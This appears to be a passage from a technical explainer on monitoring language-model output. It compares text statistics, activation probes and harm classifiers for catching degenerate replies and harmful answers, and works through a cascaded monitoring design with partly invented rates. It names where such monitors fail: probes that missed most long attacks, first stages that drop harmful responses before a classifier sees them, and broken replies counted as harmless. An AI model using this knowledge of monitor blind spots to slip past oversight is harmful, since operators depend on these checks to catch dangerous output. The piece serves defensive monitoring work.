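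These checks revealed a failure that other measures had missed. A defense called Circuit Breakers, which alters a model's internal activations, made Llama-3-8B produce garbled text on 77% of 1,320 harmless prompts. Much of it was repetition, such as "I'm" over and over. Garbled text is not a refusal, so the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 66% to 17%, which made the model look more helpful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 6.42 to 6.24.

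The program would probably still miss some word salad. About 70% of the words in one of Grok's replies were function words, far above the 8% limit, so only the gibberish classifier could have caught it.

Nobody seems to have published the share of loops or word salad that a harm classifier flags by itself. The table therefore marks which entries rest on measurements and which are inferences:

| Failure | Output statistics | Probe | Harm classifier |
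| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim loop | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) | No (inferred) |
| Reasoning that circles in new words | Mostly no (inferred) | Partly, with many false alarms (measured) | No (inferred) |
| Word salad | Partly, from entropy (measured) | Unknown | Rarely (inferred) |
| Stray foreign script | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | No (inferred) |
| Threats in capitals | Often (inferred) | If trained on threats (inferred) | If the policy covers threats (inferred) |
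| Harmful request in plain words | Poorly from perplexity, better from the first token (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) |
| Fluent harmful answer | Poorly (inferred) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) |
| Harmful answer in disguise | Only if the form is odd (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Better if it also reads the prompt (measured) |

The probes in the first two rows are Duan and colleagues' loop detectors. A probe trained on harmful text would probably miss loops, as a harm classifier does.

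### A combined design

Suppose a service sends a million responses a day, of which 500 are broken and 100 others are harmful. Text statistics and a probe both run on every response, and a large classifier reads only the responses the probe forwards. The statistics catch 90% of broken responses with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The probe forwards 5.5% of responses and the classifier blocks 0.05% of all responses, as in Anthropic's production version. The other rates are invented: the probe forwards 95% of the harmful responses, and the classifier catches 90% of those.

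| Stage | Responses read | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text statistics | 1,000,000 | 550 retries, for 450 broken responses and 100 healthy ones |
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 55,000 sent on, including 95 harmful ones |
| Large classifier | 55,000 | 500 blocked, including about 86 harmful ones |

About five out of six blocked responses are harmless, because harmful responses are so rare. If running the large classifier on every response would add 24% to the compute, running it on 5.5% of them would add about 1.3%. Exporting entropy for every token could add more overhead than that, so an operator might start with the statistics that can be computed from the text alone.

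This design does not use the statistics to select responses for the harm classifier. Suppose it instead sent the large classifier the 5.5% of responses with the most unusual entropy, and these included 30 of the 100 harmful ones. The large classifier would use the same compute as before but catch about 27 harmful responses instead of 86. A better classifier could catch at most 30.

A first stage reduces detection only when it drops harmful responses that the next stage would have caught. Suppose the classifier alone would catch 90 of 100 harmful responses, and the probe drops five of the 100. The service still catches 90 if the classifier would have missed all five anyway, but only 85 if it would have caught them all.

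Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This is an advantage when averaging the scores, but it also means that the classifier would more likely have caught a response that the probe wrongly drops. They therefore average the scores for every response the probe sends on. In their earlier cascade, they set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

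The losses are likely to be large in three situations:

- The first stage measures something other than harm, as a perplexity filter does.
- The traffic differs from the training data. The averaging probe in Google's test missed 99% of long attacks, and as a first stage it could have kept nearly all of them from a classifier able to recognize them.
- The software treats a broken response as harmless. Wertheizer and colleagues count any degenerate answer as a failed attack. In a live service, an answer could give dangerous instructions and then start to loop, so the part that users have already seen still needs a harm check.

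An operator can look for lost cases by sending the large classifier a random 1% of the responses that the first stage dropped. In the example with the entropy filter, this would find about four harmful responses a week. With the probe, it would find about one every three weeks, so the operator also needs to test the first stage regularly on known attacks.
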